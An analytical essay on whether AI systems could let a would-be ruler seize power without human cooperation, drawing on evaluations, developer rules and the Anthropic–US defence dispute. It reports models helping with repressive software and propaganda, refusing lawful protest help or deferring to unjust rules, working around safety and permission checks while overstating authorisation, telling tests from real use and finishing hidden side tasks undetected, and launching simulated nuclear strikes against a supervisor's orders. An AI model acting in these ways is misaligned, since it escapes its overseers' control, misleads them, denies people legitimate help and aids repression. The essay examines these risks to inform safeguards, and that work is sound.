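*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how honest people are when they report results themselves and when they delegate the reporting to a machine. In one task, participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting by setting the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest.

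In later experiments, participants wrote instructions for either a person or a language model. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a second task, declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat at the task reduced their compliance but usually did not end it.

A soldier who shoots at a crowd risks far more than someone who lies about a die roll, but he also faces punishment if he disobeys. We can therefore learn little about armies from the figures for people, and the AI models tested are now old. The finding about goals may apply more widely. A president could tell an AI system to keep the capital calm without mentioning parliament. Officers in Seoul could testify about the orders they received in 2024 because someone had to state them explicitly.

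### Requests for help in taking power

In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as one for a system that identifies protest organisers by their faces. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them and Grok 4 about half, while DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

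Hall then presented the requests as programming work, asking the models for routine changes to software whose code made its repressive purpose obvious. All five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores without questioning the database's purpose. Opus 4.6 once declined to improve code for targeting dissidents, but such refusals were very rare. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked their scores against human ratings.

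A plotter could therefore get more help from AI systems by asking for many small pieces of software than by asking for help with a coup. The models were in a similar position to a procurement officer who signs for patrol robots without knowing why the state wants them. But a human programmer would usually know which ministry he worked for, and might hear from colleagues what the database was for.

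Anthropic, which makes Claude, has since adopted a version of the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 measures the model's willingness to help undermine democracy, including by planning coups and self-coups. Anthropic reports that the model is much less open to misuse in general than comparable earlier ones, but that its models still occasionally comply with extreme requests, including for help with autonomous weapons, even when users make no elaborate attempt to trick them. Hall welcomed the change in his newsletter Free Systems but wants new scenarios that developers have not seen, since a model trained on a test may do well on it without being much safer elsewhere.

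*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to make someone else lose power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone. They refused the last kind 13.8% of the time when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models also refused about a fifth of sensitive requests that had nothing to do with power, so some of these refusals reflect general caution.

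These percentages do not measure how often models would refuse to help with a coup, because many of the requests concerned workplaces, markets or fiction, none specified a method, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning. The differences between models may matter more, because the average refusal rate ranged from about 1% to 35%. A plotter refused by one chatbot can try another, whereas a colonel who refuses becomes a witness. If each of five models had a 41.3% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refused would be about 1%. Real models probably refuse many of the same requests, so the chance would be higher, but the plotter needs only one that is willing and capable enough.

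AI systems help more readily with propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models using material from more than 2,100 operations in which authoritarian states tried to influence opinion abroad. Most of the models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claims more harmful.

### Refusals that help the ruler

AI can also refuse to help people who resist a ruler. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a request set in China than the same one set in a foreign democracy or an invented place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when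 the people supported the government.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused this pattern, because training data and company policy also differ. Whatever its cause, the pattern would benefit a ruler. Protests depend on people expecting others to come, and that expectation is harder to form when an assistant will discuss grievances but not help arrange a meeting.

Models can produce a similar effect even if no one designs them for a political purpose. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, and the models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases the models discussed the reasons for not obeying the rule, so they did not refuse simply because they failed to recognize those reasons. Pattison and Manuali's newsletter article about the work, also titled *Blind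 Refusal* (Philosophy of Computing, 2026), reports the same deference when users ask for help evading authoritarian measures like those in Hall's test.

An AI system that habitually follows rules hinders someone plotting to seize power, but helps him once he has closed parliament and begun to issue decrees. If an official tried to avoid carrying out an unlawful decree, his AI assistant might treat it as an ordinary regulation. A model trained to obey the law therefore also needs to be able to take account of who made the law and how.

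### The rules developers write

In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) share the worry that AI could remove a usurper's need for human cooperation. They ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, singles out this encouragement of conscientious objection as the document's most striking feature.

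When judging legitimacy under the constitution, Claude should also consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold that person to account, and whether the action depends on secrecy. A president who ignored a court ruling would fail the accountability test even if his lawyers could defend each order.

Claude's options after refusing are much more limited. Anthropic wants it to object openly, without deceiving or sabotaging the people in charge, and for now to rule out reporting them to outsiders without authorisation. Colonel Cho went further in Seoul by holding up the reinforcements. The LessWrong essay *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticises the constitution for leaving it extremely unclear how Claude should act when the people directing it are illegitimate.

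If every machine in an army openly refused to help a person seize power, that person would have no force. But if a tenth of the machines obeyed, the rest would not stop them by only refusing to help. The argument for limiting Claude to open refusal is that an AI system that resists its operators whenever it judges them illegitimate could misjudge them or be tricked into doing so.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that use its models, and those above instructions from users. Under its principles, the models should never facilitate mass surveillance or persecution, and OpenAI will not allow them to be used to erode participation in civic life. It too tells models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. These rules would cover much of what a new ruler wants, though they focus more on prohibited uses than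 on AI replacing people who might refuse.

Neither document guarantees how a system bought by an army would behave. Anthropic applies its constitution to its general-access models and says it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. In June 2025 it announced versions of Claude for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. There are good reasons for this, since intelligence analysts have to read about weapons and plots. But as a result, the public rules are least informative about the models closest to armed force, and outsiders cannot run tests like Hall's on those models.

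### Anthropic and the US defence department

In early 2026 the US defence department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hall recounts that Pete Hegseth, the department's head, called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation usually meant for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also respected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but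 in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case.

Anthropic refused during what would be the preparation step of an automate-first seizure, when courts still work and a company can say no without bloodshed. The department could still turn to another supplier, just as a ruler can replace an officer who resigns. One company's refusal is a strong check only if its competitors would also refuse or the customer cannot manage without that company. Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public while legislators could still act on it.

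Hall makes the opposing argument. A request to streamline content moderation may be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, and the company may lack the context to tell which. Unlike an elected government, a company's chief executive does not answer to voters, courts and a legislature. If he could switch off an army's software whenever he judged the army's orders to be wrong, he would hold a lot of unaccountable power.

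In a June 2026 article, Michael Gregory of Clemson University draws a different lesson, that rules written to make AI safe could also give an authoritarian government a way to force companies to comply. He points out that the government here punished a company for keeping a protection in place, whereas people who call for more AI regulation assume that the government will restrain companies on the public's behalf. Both arguments suggest that legislators should write the limits on military AI into law, so that neither a company nor the executive branch has the last word on what it will do.

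### Systems that nobody can rely on

The AI might also do things that nobody ordered. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. A company can postpone a product with that fault, but a person seizing power may have only one chance to act. A system that went beyond its orders could move against the wrong building or act a day early, which would warn the people he meant to surprise.

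Milder versions of the fault are present in released models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes cases in which the model worked around safety checks or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. If a thousand robots each made a hundred decisions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean about ten such cases a day, any of which might involve a weapon.

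The same model is somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. This would help a plotter who claimed to speak for the lawful commander, but it would help his opponents in the same way. A ruler would want machines that required proof of authority, and that proof might also show a court who had given the order.

Simulations of war are even less reassuring. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national decision-makers and, in some runs, escalated suddenly in ways that were hard to predict. In later simulations with 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. These were text games, and the models may have treated them as fiction, but a general who read the results would have reason to keep people in the chain of command.

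### A usurper's doubts about his own machines

A plotter cannot easily test whether an AI system will obey him. A loyal system, one that will refuse because its developer trained it to respect the constitution, and one with its own aims might all behave identically until he gives the decisive order. Kastner's chief executive has this problem with the AI he secretly makes loyal. Rehearsals help only if the system cannot tell them from a real seizure of power, and some evidence suggests that current models can often tell tests from real use. In tests by Anthropic, Opus 4.8 very consistently rated records of real use as more realistic than most test scenarios. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

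Suppose the plotter thinks there is a 20% chance that the system would betray him or refuse his orders, and runs a test that loyal systems always pass. If the test catches 60% of disloyal systems, a pass lowers that chance to about 9%. If disloyal systems usually recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%.

Whether either figure would stop him depends on what he has to lose. Let *a* be the chance that the seizure works if the machines obey, *m* the chance that they don't, and *u* the value of his present life, where ruling the country is worth 1 and failure 0. He goes ahead if

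*a*(1 − *m*) > *u*.

If *a* is 0.9, as in the worked comparison of the two orders, a rich company chief with *u* = 0.8 goes ahead only if *m* is below about 11%. He would act after the better test but not after the worse one. A president who expects to go to prison when he leaves office, with *u* = 0.1, would act even if *m* were 85%. Doubts about whether AI systems would obey may therefore restrain people who are already comfortable but do little to stop desperate ones.

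The calculation also implies that better ways of checking what an AI system will do could make a seizure of power more attractive. The same methods would also help auditors find secret loyalties, so their effect depends on who can use them and when. Forethought suggests that a head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it which other systems would help him with a coup, though he would have to trust its answer.

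A ruler who seizes power before automating force can test gradually whether the machines obey him. He can put them in one district, give them real orders and keep his human soldiers nearby, so that if the machines misbehave, he loses only a few robots. For a plotter who automates first, the seizure itself may be the first realistic test, although some loyal human troops would give him a fallback. Either can reduce his doubts by using simpler machines that a few people steer remotely, but he would then depend on those people.

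### Safeguards at each step

Safeguards work only while the people who operate them still have some power, so their timing matters as much as their design.

| Step | Possible safeguard | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Divided command; several suppliers; outside tests of whom the machines obey; limits on access to a company's best AI | Legislators, procurement officials, auditors, company boards |
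| Seizure | A duty to refuse unlawful orders; joint approval for using machines at home | Officers, pilots and technicians on the day; legislators and developers beforehand |
| Consolidation | Protected ways to report abuses; AI services and communications the ruler does not control | Officials, engineers, journalists, courts |
| Lasting rule | Withholding parts, software or satellite links | Foreign governments and suppliers |

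Splitting an automated force among several suppliers may not make a takeover less likely unless the machines can oppose one another. Suppose each supplier's software has a 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the whole force has a 5% chance of being compromised. With five equal suppliers and independent risks, the chance that at least a fifth of the force is compromised is 23%. If a tenth of the force could seize power for the plotter while the rest stayed passive, five suppliers would be more dangerous than one. If the lawfully controlled machines would defend the government and the plotter needed a majority, at least three of the five suppliers would have to be compromised, and the chance of that is about 0.1%.

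A country could divide control of its automated force among several commanders, but if each were forbidden to act outside their own area, the others could not defend parliament against one who tried to seize power. The law would need to specify in advance who may order the others to intervene, and the head of state should not hold that authority alone. Legislators can insist on such arrangements before they pay for the machines, but afterwards they would have to persuade the commanders to accept them.

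AI companies need safeguards of their own, because a chief executive could misuse a system before any army buys it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes written rules on which employees may use a company's most advanced internal AI and for what, with tighter access to the most capable systems. Two internal bodies would approve uses of these systems and enforce the rules, and the company would share information about the systems' abilities with government agencies. The two bodies would need some independence from the chief executive, because they might have to stop him. In Free Systems, Hall argues that a company chief or powerful official will always be able to get around restrictions inside a model, so he wants constitutional limits on the people who control AI.

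While the person seizing power still needs humans, a duty to refuse unlawful orders can apply directly to them. Armies usually teach soldiers this duty, but in an automated force the people whose refusal matters may be drone pilots, software engineers and contractors who have never had to think about it. An engineer told to remove the second approval needed to use robots within the country should know that the instruction is unlawful, whom to tell, and that the law will protect his job. Training these people costs little compared with the machines.

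Whistleblowing offers less protection as AI does more of the preparation for a power grab. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, and a company could hardly sell a model that did so on weak evidence. If AI agents write the software, check it and approve the purchase, there may be no human able to notice what the purchase is for. A legislature could require that named people who answer to it, and not to the president or the supplier, read the agents' records and have the right to stop a delivery.
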